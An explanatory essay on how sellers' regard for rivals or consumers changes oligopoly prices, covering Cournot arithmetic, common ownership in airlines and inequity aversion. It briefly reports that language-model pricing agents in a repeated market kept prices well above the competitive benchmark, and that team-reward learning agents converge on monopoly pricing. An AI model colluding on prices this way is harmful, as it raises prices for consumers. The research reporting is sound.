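# Concern for Rivals, Concern for Consumers, and Collusion Between Sellers

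## Whose payoffs a seller counts, and what that does to price

Economic models of competition usually assume that sellers care only about their own profit. Real sellers, and the software agents that now set prices for some of them, may also care about what happens to others. How that concern affects prices depends on whose payoffs the seller cares about. Suppose a town has two bakers, both of whom an observer could call prosocial. One will not undercut her competitor because she does not want to ruin him, and this keeps bread expensive. The other keeps bread cheap because he will not charge his customers more than he thinks a loaf is worth.

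### Oligopoly and its benchmarks

The bakers form an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others' profits. Economists mostly describe such markets with one of two models. In Cournot competition, the firms choose quantities at the same time, and the price adjusts so that buyers take everything on offer. In Bertrand competition, the firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much to buy from each firm. The usual prediction in both models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

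*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains that under Bertrand competition, identical firms selling an identical product end up charging marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, because the cheapest seller takes every customer. If the products differ a little, a firm that charges more than its rival keeps some of its customers, so equilibrium prices stay above marginal cost. Under Cournot competition, prices stay above marginal cost even when the products are identical.

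A "competitive" price can mean two things. It can be a price equal to marginal cost, which results when every firm takes the price as given. It can also be the single-period equilibrium, the price that self-interested sellers would set if they competed for only one period. This price usually lies between marginal cost and the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. A supracompetitive price is one above the single-period equilibrium, the benchmark that research on pricing algorithms mostly uses.

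Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, summed over all buyers. A customer who would have paid up to 5 for a loaf and gets it for 3 contributes 2. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus all sellers' profits. In a five-firm example from *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018), all five firms went from taking the price as given to exploiting their influence over it. Joint profit rose from 1,207 to 1,628, and total welfare fell from 39,064 to 39,015. Consumer surplus fell by about 469, and roughly nine tenths of that became profit.

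In that example, when a single firm began to exploit its influence, its own profit rose by less than 2, while the joint profit of the five rose by 81. Nearly all the benefit of one seller's restraint goes to its competitors. A seller who cares about its competitors takes into account this benefit, which a self-interested seller would ignore.

### A common objective

A single formula covers most of the motives that matter here. Seller *i* maximizes

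own profit + λ × (rivals' profits) + θ × (consumer surplus).

The rival weight λ is how much a seller values a competitor's profit relative to its own. A seller with λ = 0.5 would give up as much as 50 cents of its own profit to raise a competitor's profit by one dollar. The consumer weight θ is how much the seller values consumer surplus, also relative to its own profit.

*Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020) traces the rival part of the formula back to the economist Edgeworth, who wrote of "coefficients of effective sympathy". The paper studies common ownership, where managers may count a competitor's profit because their shareholders also hold stakes in that competitor. Only the ratio between the weights affects a seller's choice. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, divides a producer's whole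 objective by the coefficient on its own profit, which leaves the producer's best choice unchanged. Two sellers need not give each other's profit the same weight. In one of that study's examples, a refiner counts another producer's profit in full, while that producer counts the refiner's at one half.

A seller with λ = θ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with λ = θ = 1 maximizes total welfare. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several software agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, designers often use a team reward, which gives every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. This works well when the outcome affects only the agents. Among sellers, the sum of rewards is joint profit, so a team reward means λ = 1 and θ = 0, and the agents learn to do what a monopolist would do.

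*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs. This definition is standard in game theory, but it hides the effect on buyers, who are not players in a Cournot game. The game's "social optimum" is therefore the monopoly output, and Apt and Schäfer note that its price is higher than the equilibrium price. They then ask how large a share of this social welfare one would have to add to each player's payoff before the players chose the optimum of their own accord. A finite share is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but no finite share is enough in Cournot or Bertrand competition, which benefits buyers.

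Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, also fits the formula. It uses an angle φ to describe how a person trades their own payoff against another's. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the standard version, with weight cos φ on oneself and sin φ on the other person. Dividing both weights by cos φ makes the other person's weight tan φ, so with one rival λ = tan φ. An angle of 0° is selfish, and 45° means equal weights, the same as a team reward for two. Psychologists commonly draw the line between individualists and prosocial people at 22.45°, which is λ ≈ 0.41 if the angle is read literally as a weight.

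McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, built this weighting into learning agents, but when an agent faces several others, sin φ multiplies the average of their rewards. Relative to its own reward, the agent therefore gives each of its n − 1 rivals a weight of tan φ/(n − 1). An agent at 45° with five rivals counts each rival's reward one fifth as much as its own, whereas a team reward would count them all equally.

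An orientation can also come from an instruction. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models orientation profiles taken from human participants. The models then played a game in which two players take turns either to end it and keep the larger share of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow. The higher the angle, the less likely a model generally was to end the game. Without a profile, the models' measured orientation shifted with the type of prompt and the order of the options, so it doesn't look much like a settled trait. The more important limit for markets is that both the game and the orientation test involve only two parties. A high angle indicates that an agent will be generous to the other player, but it doesn't measure concern for a buyer outside the game, and in the formula that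 means θ = 0.

A constant weight λ on a rival's profit cannot represent inequity aversion, the dislike of earning less than others (envy) or more than others (guilt). An envious seller that has fallen behind wants its rival's profit to shrink, but once ahead, the same seller may feel guilt and want that profit to grow. The sign of λ would therefore have to change at the point where profits are equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) accordingly treats altruism and fairness as separate preferences of a learning agent.

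A method's name doesn't tell you which kind it is. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) introduced social value orientation to learning agents by penalizing each agent when the ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others misses a target. At a target of 45°, the penalty is zero whenever rewards are equal. Two identical sellers with that target would incur no penalty whether both charged the competitive price or the monopoly price, because their rewards would be equal either way.

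### Two firms in a linear market

An example shows how the weights affect prices. Two firms sell the same product and choose quantities q₁ and q₂, with total output Q = q₁ + q₂. The margin, price minus unit cost, is 120 − Q, so firm 1 earns q₁(120 − Q). Demand is a straight line, so consumer surplus is the area of a triangle, Q²/2.

Firm 1 chooses q₁ to maximize

q₁(120 − Q) + λq₂(120 − Q) + θQ²/2.

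One more unit from firm 1 earns the margin, 120 − Q. It also lowers the price by 1 on every unit in the market. Firm 1 loses q₁ on its own sales, its rival loses q₂, and consumers gain Q. At the best choice these effects balance:

120 − Q − q₁ − λq₂ + θQ = 0.

Firm 2 faces the mirror image. When both produce Q/2, the condition becomes 120 = Q(3 + λ − 2θ)/2, and so

Q = 240/(3 + λ − 2θ).

A larger λ raises the denominator and cuts output. A larger θ does the opposite, at twice the rate.

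| What both sellers count | λ | θ | Total output | Price minus cost | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Half of the rival's profit | 0.5 | 0 | 68.6 | 51.4 | 3,527 | 2,351 | 5,878 |
| Joint profit (team reward) | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| A quarter of consumer surplus | 0 | 0.25 | 96 | 24 | 2,304 | 4,608 | 6,912 |
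| Total welfare | 1 | 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The selfish row is the textbook Cournot equilibrium, with 40 units from each firm. The team reward produces exactly the monopoly outcome, in which the sellers together gain 400 and buyers lose 1,400 compared with the selfish row. That outcome requires a rival weight of 1, which is why Apt and Schäfer find that no finite share of joint profit suffices. If each seller adds α times joint profit to its own payoff, its rival weight is α/(1 + α), which approaches 1 as α grows but never reaches it. Two sellers who only just count as prosocial by the psychologists' 22.45° line would charge a margin of about 49.7, almost a quarter above the selfish margin of 40.

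Malice toward rivals, by contrast, helps buyers. Sellers with λ = −0.5, who would pay 50 cents to cost a competitor a dollar, produce 96 units at a margin of 24. Sellers with θ = 0.25 set the same price out of regard for their customers, so a buyer could not tell the two motives apart from the price alone.

The weights cancel when θ = λ/2. The denominator is then 3 again, and the market returns to 80 units and a margin of 40, however large the weights are. A consumer weight half the size of the rival weight is enough because each seller counts all consumers, including its competitor's. When a seller expands, every buyer pays less, so consumers gain Q, while the competitor loses only on its own half of the sales. With no weight on the rival, θ = 0.5 brings the price down to cost.

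With more firms this advantage shrinks. For n identical firms the same steps give

Q = 120n/(n + 1 + λ(n − 1) − nθ),

and the weights cancel when θ = λ(n − 1)/n. Two firms need a consumer weight of half the rival weight, five firms need four fifths of it, and in a large group the two must be nearly equal. The reason is that a seller's competitors together make the fraction (n − 1)/n of all sales, so their combined loss from a price cut approaches the buyers' gain.

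Backus and colleagues stress that how far these results carry over to other markets depends on how the firms compete. In Bertrand competition with identical products, two firms that charge the same price and split a profit of Π each value the outcome at Π/2 + λΠ/2, where λ is the weight each puts on the other's profit. A firm that undercuts by a cent keeps almost all of Π, which is better for any λ below 1. If the firms compete for only one period, the price therefore still falls to cost, and a seller who counts her rival's profit at 90 percent behaves just like a selfish one.

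With differentiated products, the rival weight λ affects price again. In the pricing equation that Backus and colleagues use, it acts like an extra production cost equal to λ times the share of a firm's additional customers who come from the rival, times the rival's margin. If half of those customers come from a rival who earns 40 a unit, a seller with λ = 0.5 prices as though each unit cost 10 more to make. The Cournot table is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, but its exact figures apply only to its own market.

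### Prices that rest on an agreement

So far each firm has met its competitor once. Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep the price high together and punish any seller who undercuts the others. Collusion is conduct by several sellers that keeps prices above the competitive level. It can be explicit or tacit, a distinction Bichler and colleagues take from the OECD. Explicit collusion rests on an agreement between the firms, while in tacit collusion each firm decides for itself, knowing that the others will respond.

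An agreement to charge the monopoly price is hard to keep, because each firm would earn more this period by breaking it. What holds it together is the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, so that a patient firm has a δ near 1. Suppose both firms stick to the agreement until someone cheats and then return for good to the one-period equilibrium, an arrangement that economists call a trigger strategy. Write C for a firm's payoff per period under the agreement, D for its payoff in the period when it cheats, and P for its payoff per period during the punishment. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

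C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ δ* = (D − C)/(D − P).

The critical discount factor, δ*, is the lowest weight on the future at which sellers keep to the collusive price. Its numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. A lower δ* means less patient sellers can collude too.

For selfish firms in the linear market, collusion means 30 units each at a margin of 60, and C = 1,800. A firm that cheats while its competitor still produces 30 does best with 45 units. The margin falls to 45, and D = 2,025. Punishment is the selfish equilibrium of 40 units each, with P = 1,600. So

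δ* = (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600) = 225/425 = 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* (2022) has the same 9/17 for a market of a different size, because rescaling demand multiplies all three payoffs by the same number.

The critical discount factor rises with the number of firms. In the linear market it is 4/7 with three firms and about 0.75 with ten, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, shows that it approaches 1 as the number grows. It also depends on the punishment. The chapter describes a "carrot and stick" scheme in which, after either firm cheats, both flood the market for one period and then return to the cartel output, provided that both took part in the flooding. If production costs nothing and the flooding brings the price to zero, this scheme lowers the critical discount factor in the two-firm market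 from 9/17 to 1/8.

Prices can thus rise in two ways. A change in what sellers want can raise the one-period price without any agreement, threat or repeated interaction, as the λ rows of the table show. Alternatively, the one-period outcome can stay the same while an agreement to charge more becomes easier to sustain. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same distinction between margins that firms earn in one-period equilibrium and margins that come from repeated play. Its example is Miller and Weinberg's study of the merger of the American brewers Miller and Coors, where part of the effect on price arose because the brewers stopped pricing as one-period competitors.

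An experiment on AI sellers isolates the role of repeated play. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language model agents set prices in a repeated Bertrand market and told each to maximize its own profit, so λ and θ were both zero. Only the time horizon in the instructions changed. Two agents with a short horizon charged about the one-period equilibrium price, and two with a long horizon charged 22 percent more. The excess was only 3 percent with five patient agents, roughly as theory predicts, although it was 36 percent with three. Keppo and colleagues call the high prices collusion because they were stable and above the benchmark, but say their experiments do not identify how the agents arrived at them. Concern for a rival cannot explain the gap, since the instructions did not ask for any.

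The two routes can move price in opposite directions. Once a seller counts anyone else's payoff, C, D and P in the formula are values of its whole objective rather than its profits alone. Giving weight to a rival's payoff makes cheating less tempting, because the cheater also cares about the rival's loss. It also makes punishment milder, because the one-period equilibrium to which the firms return has a higher price than it would without that weight.

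## Common ownership: firms that count their rivals' profits

When a firm's owners also hold shares in its rival, the firm can have a positive rival weight without any goodwill toward the rival. A price cut that wins customers from the rival reduces what the owners earn from those shares, so managers who act in the owners' interest will take that loss into account.

Edgeworth called such a weight the "coefficient of effective sympathy" in 1881. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, still use the term, although the weights they describe come from shared shareholders, not from any feeling of sympathy.

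Rival firms now have many shareholders in common. Mutual funds and other institutions own most of the shares in American public companies, and the largest of them hold stakes in nearly every big firm. At the end of 2016, seven investors held almost half of American Airlines, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest.

### From shareholdings to a rival weight

The derivation that Backus and colleagues give needs two assumptions. An investor's return is the sum of its shares of each firm's profit, and managers maximize a weighted average of their investors' returns. Let β₁ and β₂ be the fractions of firms 1 and 2 that an investor owns, and let γ be that investor's influence over firm 1. With profits π₁ and π₂, firm 1's managers maximize the sum over all investors of

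γ(β₁π₁ + β₂π₂).

Dividing by the total coefficient on π₁ leaves π₁ + λπ₂, where

λ = (sum of γβ₂)/(sum of γβ₁).

Suppose Anna owns 75 percent of firm 1 and 25 percent of firm 2, and Ben owns the rest of both. Suppose also that each has influence in proportion to their shares, the usual assumption in this research. Firm 1's managers then give Anna's return a weight of 0.75 and Ben's a weight of 0.25. The coefficient on firm 1's profit is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the coefficient on firm 2's profit is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so λ = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. Firm 2 has the same λ by symmetry, and the margin in the linear market rises from 40 to 53.3.

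But Anna has a majority of the votes in firm 1 and could run it as she likes. In that case only her holdings count, and λ = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. If Ben runs firm 2 the same way, the margin is 48. The price increase is then two fifths smaller, even though shareholdings haven't changed. Backus and colleagues therefore see the controversy as being about the choice of γ, and they find little guidance on it in research on corporate governance. Price data can't settle the choice either, because an industry has a handful of firms and several thousand investors.

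When influence is proportional to ownership, a small stake can also produce a large weight on the rival's profit. For example, a fund might own 10 percent of each of two firms, while 9,000 small investors in each firm hold 0.01 percent apiece and own nothing of the other. The formula multiplies each investor's influence by its stake, so the small investors count for almost nothing, and λ is 0.99. The formula implies that the firms would price almost like a monopolist, even though investors with no interest in the rival own 90 percent of each firm.

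The weight a firm puts on a rival's profit can exceed 1. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, calculated these weights among ten American airlines at the end of 2014. They measured each shareholder's influence by how often its votes would decide an election, which gives a majority owner complete control. American Airlines put a weight of 1.15 on United's profit, largely because its biggest shareholder, Capital Group, held about 5 percent of the votes at American and 11 percent at United. United put a weight of 0.53 on American's profit and 0.10 on that of Frontier, a smaller airline.

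### The airline dispute

Airlines became the main test of the theory because the United States government publishes a large sample of ticket prices and each route can serve as a separate market. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) asked whether fares on a route rose when the airlines flying it came to share more of their owners. They used more than a million observations from between 2001 and 2014, each giving one airline's average fare on one route in one quarter.

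Their measure extends the standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For each firm and each of its rivals, their measure also adds the product of the two market shares multiplied by the firm's rival weight, λ. A route split equally between two airlines scores 5,000 on the standard index. If each airline has a λ of 0.6, common ownership adds 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.6 = 3,000. In 2014, common ownership added an average of about 2,500 across routes. For comparison, a merger that adds more than 200 in a highly concentrated market is presumed likely to increase market power under American merger guidelines.

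Azar and colleagues estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that investors bought into several airlines because they expected demand to grow, and that this demand raised fares. The researchers also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so forecasts about fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. The researchers compared routes that the purchase affected more with routes that it affected less, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent and that the purchase itself raised them by about half a percent.

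One weakness of the measure is that it contains market shares, which respond to the same things as prices. Backus and colleagues point out that the extended index has a clear link to prices only under a symmetric form of Cournot competition. If firms set prices instead, a regression on the index can show a positive or negative effect even when ownership has no effect.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the roles of ownership and market shares in the common ownership measure. The measure was still associated with higher fares when they combined real market shares with placebo ownership, but not when they combined real ownership with placebo market shares. They concluded that market shares had produced the original correlation. They also found that it weakened sharply under other reasonable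 assumptions about how shareholders exert control, or about what rights they keep in a bankrupt airline. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied.

The original researchers, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, replied the same year in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022). They argued that the placebo did not hold market shares fixed. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but kept the other shares unchanged. With three equal airlines and a λ of 0.5, the common-ownership term starts at 0.33, on a scale where a monopoly scores 1. If one airline leaves, the term drops to 0.11, though no shareholding has changed. The placebo therefore moved with the number of airlines on the route, which itself affects fares.

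Azar and colleagues built an alternative to the original index that adds up changes in λ from one quarter to the next, counting only airlines present in both. This measure was unrelated to market shares, and higher values were still associated with higher fares. When they used it to isolate the part of the original index that came from ownership, the estimated effect was larger than their original estimate.

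The reply is convincing on the placebo, since the flaw follows from simple arithmetic, but it doesn't settle how shareholders exert control. To test the role of bankruptcy, the 2017 study left out the quarters in which a major airline was bankrupt and obtained similar estimates, while Dennis and colleagues kept those quarters and changed the rights they assigned to shareholders. There is decent evidence that fares rise when airlines come to share owners, but the size of the effect, and how much of it common ownership causes, remain uncertain.

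### Estimates for the whole economy

For the 1,500 largest American firms, Azar and Vives calculate that the average weight on the profit of another firm in the same industry rose from 0.41 in 1985 to 0.72 in 2017. These figures assume proportional influence and cover only firms with publicly traded shares. Private firms make more than half of all sales, and if they share no owners with their competitors, the averages fall to 0.07 in 1985 and 0.124 in 2017. In the linear market, a λ of 0.72 gives a margin of 55.5, close to the monopoly margin of 60, while a λ of 0.124 gives 43.2.

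Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, estimate how much harm such weights would cause. They infer which firms compete from the words public companies use to describe their business in annual reports, treating firms that share more vocabulary as selling closer substitutes. They then solve a Cournot model of all the firms twice, once with the weights on rivals' profits that shareholdings imply and once with those weights set to zero.

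In Ederer and Pellegrino's model, common ownership raised profits in 2021 from $2.17 trillion to $3.30 trillion and cut consumer surplus from $7.40 trillion to $5.00 trillion. Buyers lost a little over two dollars for each dollar firms gained. The net loss was 13.2 percent of the total surplus the firms would have generated without common ownership, up from 1.4 percent in 1995. These effects come entirely from each firm's own choice of output, because the model excludes any effect of common ownership on firms' ability to sustain a price agreement.

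Their model assumes that firms count each other's profits, so their figures hold only if the theory is right and are not evidence for it. The figures also depend on which other firms are in the market. When Ederer and Pellegrino added private and foreign firms that share no owners with the rest, the loss shrank to about a third, partly because those firms expanded as the others held back.

### Whether managers follow their shareholders

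A firm's manager may not care what a diversified shareholder would prefer. Many of the largest common owners are index funds, which buy every share in a market index without judging individual firms. Azar and Vives cite evidence that index funds vote against management less often than active funds. They also cite the legal scholars Bebchuk and Hirst, who argue that index fund managers may have too little incentive to monitor companies. A fund with thousands of holdings also seems unlikely to advise an airline on fares.

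Part of the answer is that funds that invest passively still vote their shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold close to 20 percent of the average public company in the United States, enough for their votes to decide many elections. According to a study that Azar and Vives cite, a 10 percent increase in the votes withheld from a director makes that director 24 percent more likely to leave.

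Another answer requires no influence from the funds. Azar and colleagues suggest that managers left to themselves may prefer a "quiet life" to a price war. An owner with a large stake in only one airline has a reason to push its managers to compete harder, as some activist hedge funds have done, but a fund that owns all the airlines does not. As diversified funds replace concentrated owners, managers face less of this pressure, and fares can stay high without anyone asking for it. If this is what happens, managers set prices as if they cared about the rival's profits, but they do so for their own comfort, so λ describes the firm's behavior and not its managers' motives.

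Ederer and Pellegrino estimate how much the objection matters by varying who influences the firm. If only investors with at least 5 percent of the shares count, the loss in 2021 is 9.2 percent of total surplus. If large diversified investors pay limited attention to each firm, it is 10.2 percent. The loss changes most, to around 3.5 percent, when managers can protect themselves against shareholders and so apply only about 29 percent of the rival weight that ownership implies. Including private and foreign firms lowers it further, to about 1.5 percent. For Anna and Ben's firms, the same discount would reduce λ from 0.6 to 0.17 and the margin from 53.3 to 44.4.

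### Owners who hold the whole economy

Barbara Novick, then a vice chair of BlackRock, made a different objection in 2019. She argued that an index fund holds shares in companies that buy airline tickets as well as in airlines, so it may lose as much from high fares through those companies as it gains through the airlines.

Azar and Vives work this out in a general equilibrium model, which covers all markets at once. When one industry expands, its product becomes cheaper relative to those of other industries, which benefits the firms in those industries. A firm ignores this benefit if its owners hold shares only in its own industry, but it has a reason to produce more if they also hold shares in the others.

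Let λ be the weight on rivals in the same industry, as before, and let ω be the weight on firms in other industries. In the version of the model that Azar and Vives use for airlines, the markup of a firm in a small industry, as a share of its price, is

[s + (1 − s)λ − ω]/ε,

where s is the firm's market share and ε measures how readily consumers switch between the products of different industries. With two equal firms in each industry and ε = 3, the value Azar and Vives use in their simulations, the markups are:

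| Weight on the rival (λ) | Weight on firms in other industries (ω) | Markup as a share of price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

If firms care only about other firms in their industry, more concern raises the markup. If they care equally about all firms, the formula reduces to s(1 − λ)/ε, and more concern lowers the markup. The same strength of concern can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on how many others it covers.

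The markup vanishes in the last row, even though a weight of 1 on every firm's profit seems to describe a monopoly over the entire economy. This happens because owners in this model spend their profits on the goods that their firms sell, and managers take that into account. Owners who hold every firm would lose as much from a markup as buyers as they would gain as shareholders, so common ownership in effect brings some concern for consumers.

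Ederer and Pellegrino reject this part of the model because they think managers could not realistically keep track of what thousands of investors buy. In their own model, managers consider only the profits in investors' portfolios, so full common ownership produces the monopoly outcome. Consumer surplus in 2021 would then be $3.49 trillion, less than half of what it would be with no common ownership. The two models give completely different results for the same pattern of shareholding, mainly because only in one do managers consider that their shareholders are also customers.

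Airline fares fit the distinction between narrow and broad ownership fairly well. Using data from 2001 to 2019, Azar and Vives replaced the disputed concentration index with the weights themselves and corrected for the influence of market shares. In their estimate with the most control variables, an increase of 0.1 in an airline's weight on other airlines was associated with fares about 1.6 percent higher, and the same increase in its weight on large firms outside the industry with fares about 1.4 percent lower. At average levels of both weights, the combined effect was to raise fares by less than 2 percent. Common ownership through shareholders other than BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with higher fares. Common ownership through those three was associated with lower fares overall, although this result was not statistically significant in every version.

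The effects of the two weights are hard to separate because an airline with a high weight on other airlines usually has a high weight on everyone else too (the correlation is 0.90). Mergers between financial institutions changed both weights for reasons unrelated to fares, and estimates based on these mergers show effects in the same directions, which makes the finding more credible.

The airline version of the model assumes that firms cannot affect wages. Azar and Vives's 2021 model drops this assumption and divides people into owners, who live on profits, and workers, who own no shares. Firms with common owners then hire less to keep wages down across the whole portfolio. In an economy with many industries and two firms in each, and again with ε = 3, broader ownership raises output only if a 1 percent rise in wages increases the labor supply by more than 5 percent. Azar and Vives use a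 figure of about 0.6 percent, so in their model the harm through wages outweighs the benefit through prices. With complete diversification, the markup on goods disappears, but wages stay as low as a single employer would set them because workers still own no shares. If everyone were an owner, a worker and a consumer in equal measure, this wage distortion would disappear too.

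## Sellers who dislike unequal profits

Whether a seller with inequity aversion wants to avoid hurting its rival's profits depends on which of them earns more, while shareholdings give a firm the same reason to do so in either case.

The usual model of inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. If two firms earn π₁ and π₂, firm 1 maximizes

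π₁ − α × max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β × max(π₁ − π₂, 0).

Firm 1 loses α for every dollar it is behind (envy) and β for every dollar it is ahead (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that β is below 1, because someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead.

When firm 1 is ahead, its objective is (1 − β)π₁ + βπ₂, so its rival weight is λ = β/(1 − β). When it is behind, its objective is (1 + α)π₁ − απ₂, so λ = −α/(1 + α). For a seller with β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, λ is 1/3 when she is ahead and −1/3 when she is behind. She would give up a dollar to raise her rival's profit by three dollars in the first case, and to cut it by three dollars in the second.

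Behavior in experiments depends on who is ahead. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) ran a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on a second, who then decides whether to share. When Stringhi doubled the first player's starting sum, the rate of sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent.

### A range of equilibria

Santos-Pinto (2007), in *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition*, used Fehr and Schmidt's function in a model of Cournot competition and found a range of one-period equilibria instead of a single one.

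To see why in the linear market, suppose that both firms produce q, so that the margin is 120 − 2q and profits are equal. If firm 1 makes one more unit, it earns the margin but loses q on its other sales, and its rival also loses q. Firm 1 is now ahead, so guilt applies. The change in its objective is

(1 − β)(120 − 2q − q) − βq = (1 − β)(120 − 2q) − q.

Firm 1 doesn't gain from expanding if this is zero or less, which means q is at least 120(1 − β)/(3 − 2β). If it makes one unit less, it earns less than its rival, so envy applies. The same steps show that it doesn't gain from cutting back if q is at most 120(1 + α)/(3 + 2α). Any common output between the two limits is an equilibrium.

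With β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, each firm can produce anything from 36 to 45 units. At 36, one more unit would raise firm 1's profit by 12 and reduce its rival's profit by 36. Firm 1 gives its rival's loss a third of the weight it gives its own gain, so the two cancel.

| Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Lowest total output | Margin there | Highest total output | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
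| 0.25 | 0.5 | 72 | 48 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.331 | 0.467 | 68.7 | 51.3 | 89.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 96 | 24 |

Guilt extends the range of equilibria toward higher prices, and envy extends it toward lower ones. At β = 0.5, a seller who is ahead values a rival's dollar as much as her own, and the monopoly output of 60 becomes an equilibrium. As envy grows without limit, the highest equilibrium output approaches 120 units, where price equals cost. Santos-Pinto finds that compassion (the paper's word for guilt) can benefit firms and harm consumers, while envy can do the reverse.

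The third row uses average values from Nunnari and Pozzi (2022). *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. People vary a great deal around these averages, and about 40 percent of the estimates of α were zero or negative. Estimates from strategic games showed more envy and less guilt than those from tasks in which one person decides alone. A market is a strategic setting, so the averages may overstate how much guilt raises prices and understate how much envy lowers them.

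The model doesn't determine where in the range the firms end up. The range always includes the selfish outcome of 40 units each. But when profits are equal, neither firm feels envy or guilt, so both prefer the point with the highest profit. In the second row, that point is 36 units each, which earns each firm 1,728, compared with 1,600 at the selfish outcome.

Talking can therefore help these sellers collude when it would not help selfish firms. If two selfish firms that will meet only once agree to produce 36 units each, either can gain by making 42 instead. Two firms with β = 0.25 have no reason to break the same agreement, even without the threat of future punishment.

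Inequity aversion also changes how the firms respond to each other. A selfish Cournot firm expands when its rival cuts back, but an inequity-averse firm does so only when their outputs are far apart. In the second row, if the rival produces between 36 and 45 units, the firm's best reply is to produce the same amount. Within that range, if one firm cuts output, the other matches the cut, which an outside observer could easily mistake for cartel discipline.

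This range is less secure than the arithmetic makes it look, because it depends on guilt having its full strength from the first dollar of a lead, as it does in Fehr and Schmidt's function. Santos-Pinto shows that if guilt and envy built up gradually instead, identical firms would return to the selfish equilibrium, because a small change from equal profits would cause almost no guilt or envy. This is why Bolton and Ockenfels's well-known model of inequity aversion has no effect on identical Cournot firms. Fehr and Schmidt themselves acknowledge that some people's guilt does not seem to grow in a straight line.

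### Why two sellers differ from four

*Experimental Cournot oligopoly and inequity aversion* (İriş and Santos-Pinto, 2013) uses the model to explain a pattern that Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in laboratory markets in 2004. Pairs of sellers sometimes colluded, and groups of three came close to the selfish equilibrium. Groups of four or more never colluded, and some of these larger groups competed very hard.

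The explanation depends on sellers differing in how much guilt and envy they feel. Every seller has to be willing to stay at an equilibrium, so the seller with the least guilt sets the lower limit on output, and the seller with the least envy sets the upper limit. One purely selfish seller reduces the range to the selfish outcome. If guilt and envy vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very little of either.

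Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a review of the evidence that purely self-interested people are a minority. But even a minority is enough to put at least one such person in most randomly chosen groups of sellers. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to bargaining experiments, 30 percent of people feel no guilt, 30 percent have β = 0.25 and 40 percent have β = 0.6. The chance that everyone in a randomly chosen group feels guilt is therefore 49 percent for two sellers, 34 percent for three and 24 percent for four.

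The monopoly outcome is even harder to reach. İriş and Santos-Pinto write that β = 1/2 is enough, but by their own formula this holds only for two firms. The guilt penalty is spread over all rivals, so with n firms every seller needs a β of at least (n − 1)/n. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, both sellers would meet this threshold in 16 percent of pairs. With three sellers the threshold is 2/3, which is higher than any β in the distribution.

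Adding more sellers does not by itself stop guilt from raising the margin, though. If five sellers all had β = 0.25, the margin could reach 25.3, which is 26 percent above the selfish margin of 20 for five firms. For two such sellers, the increase is 20 percent. Bringing the price down requires a seller who feels less guilt than the others, and a group of identical sellers has no such member, however large it is.

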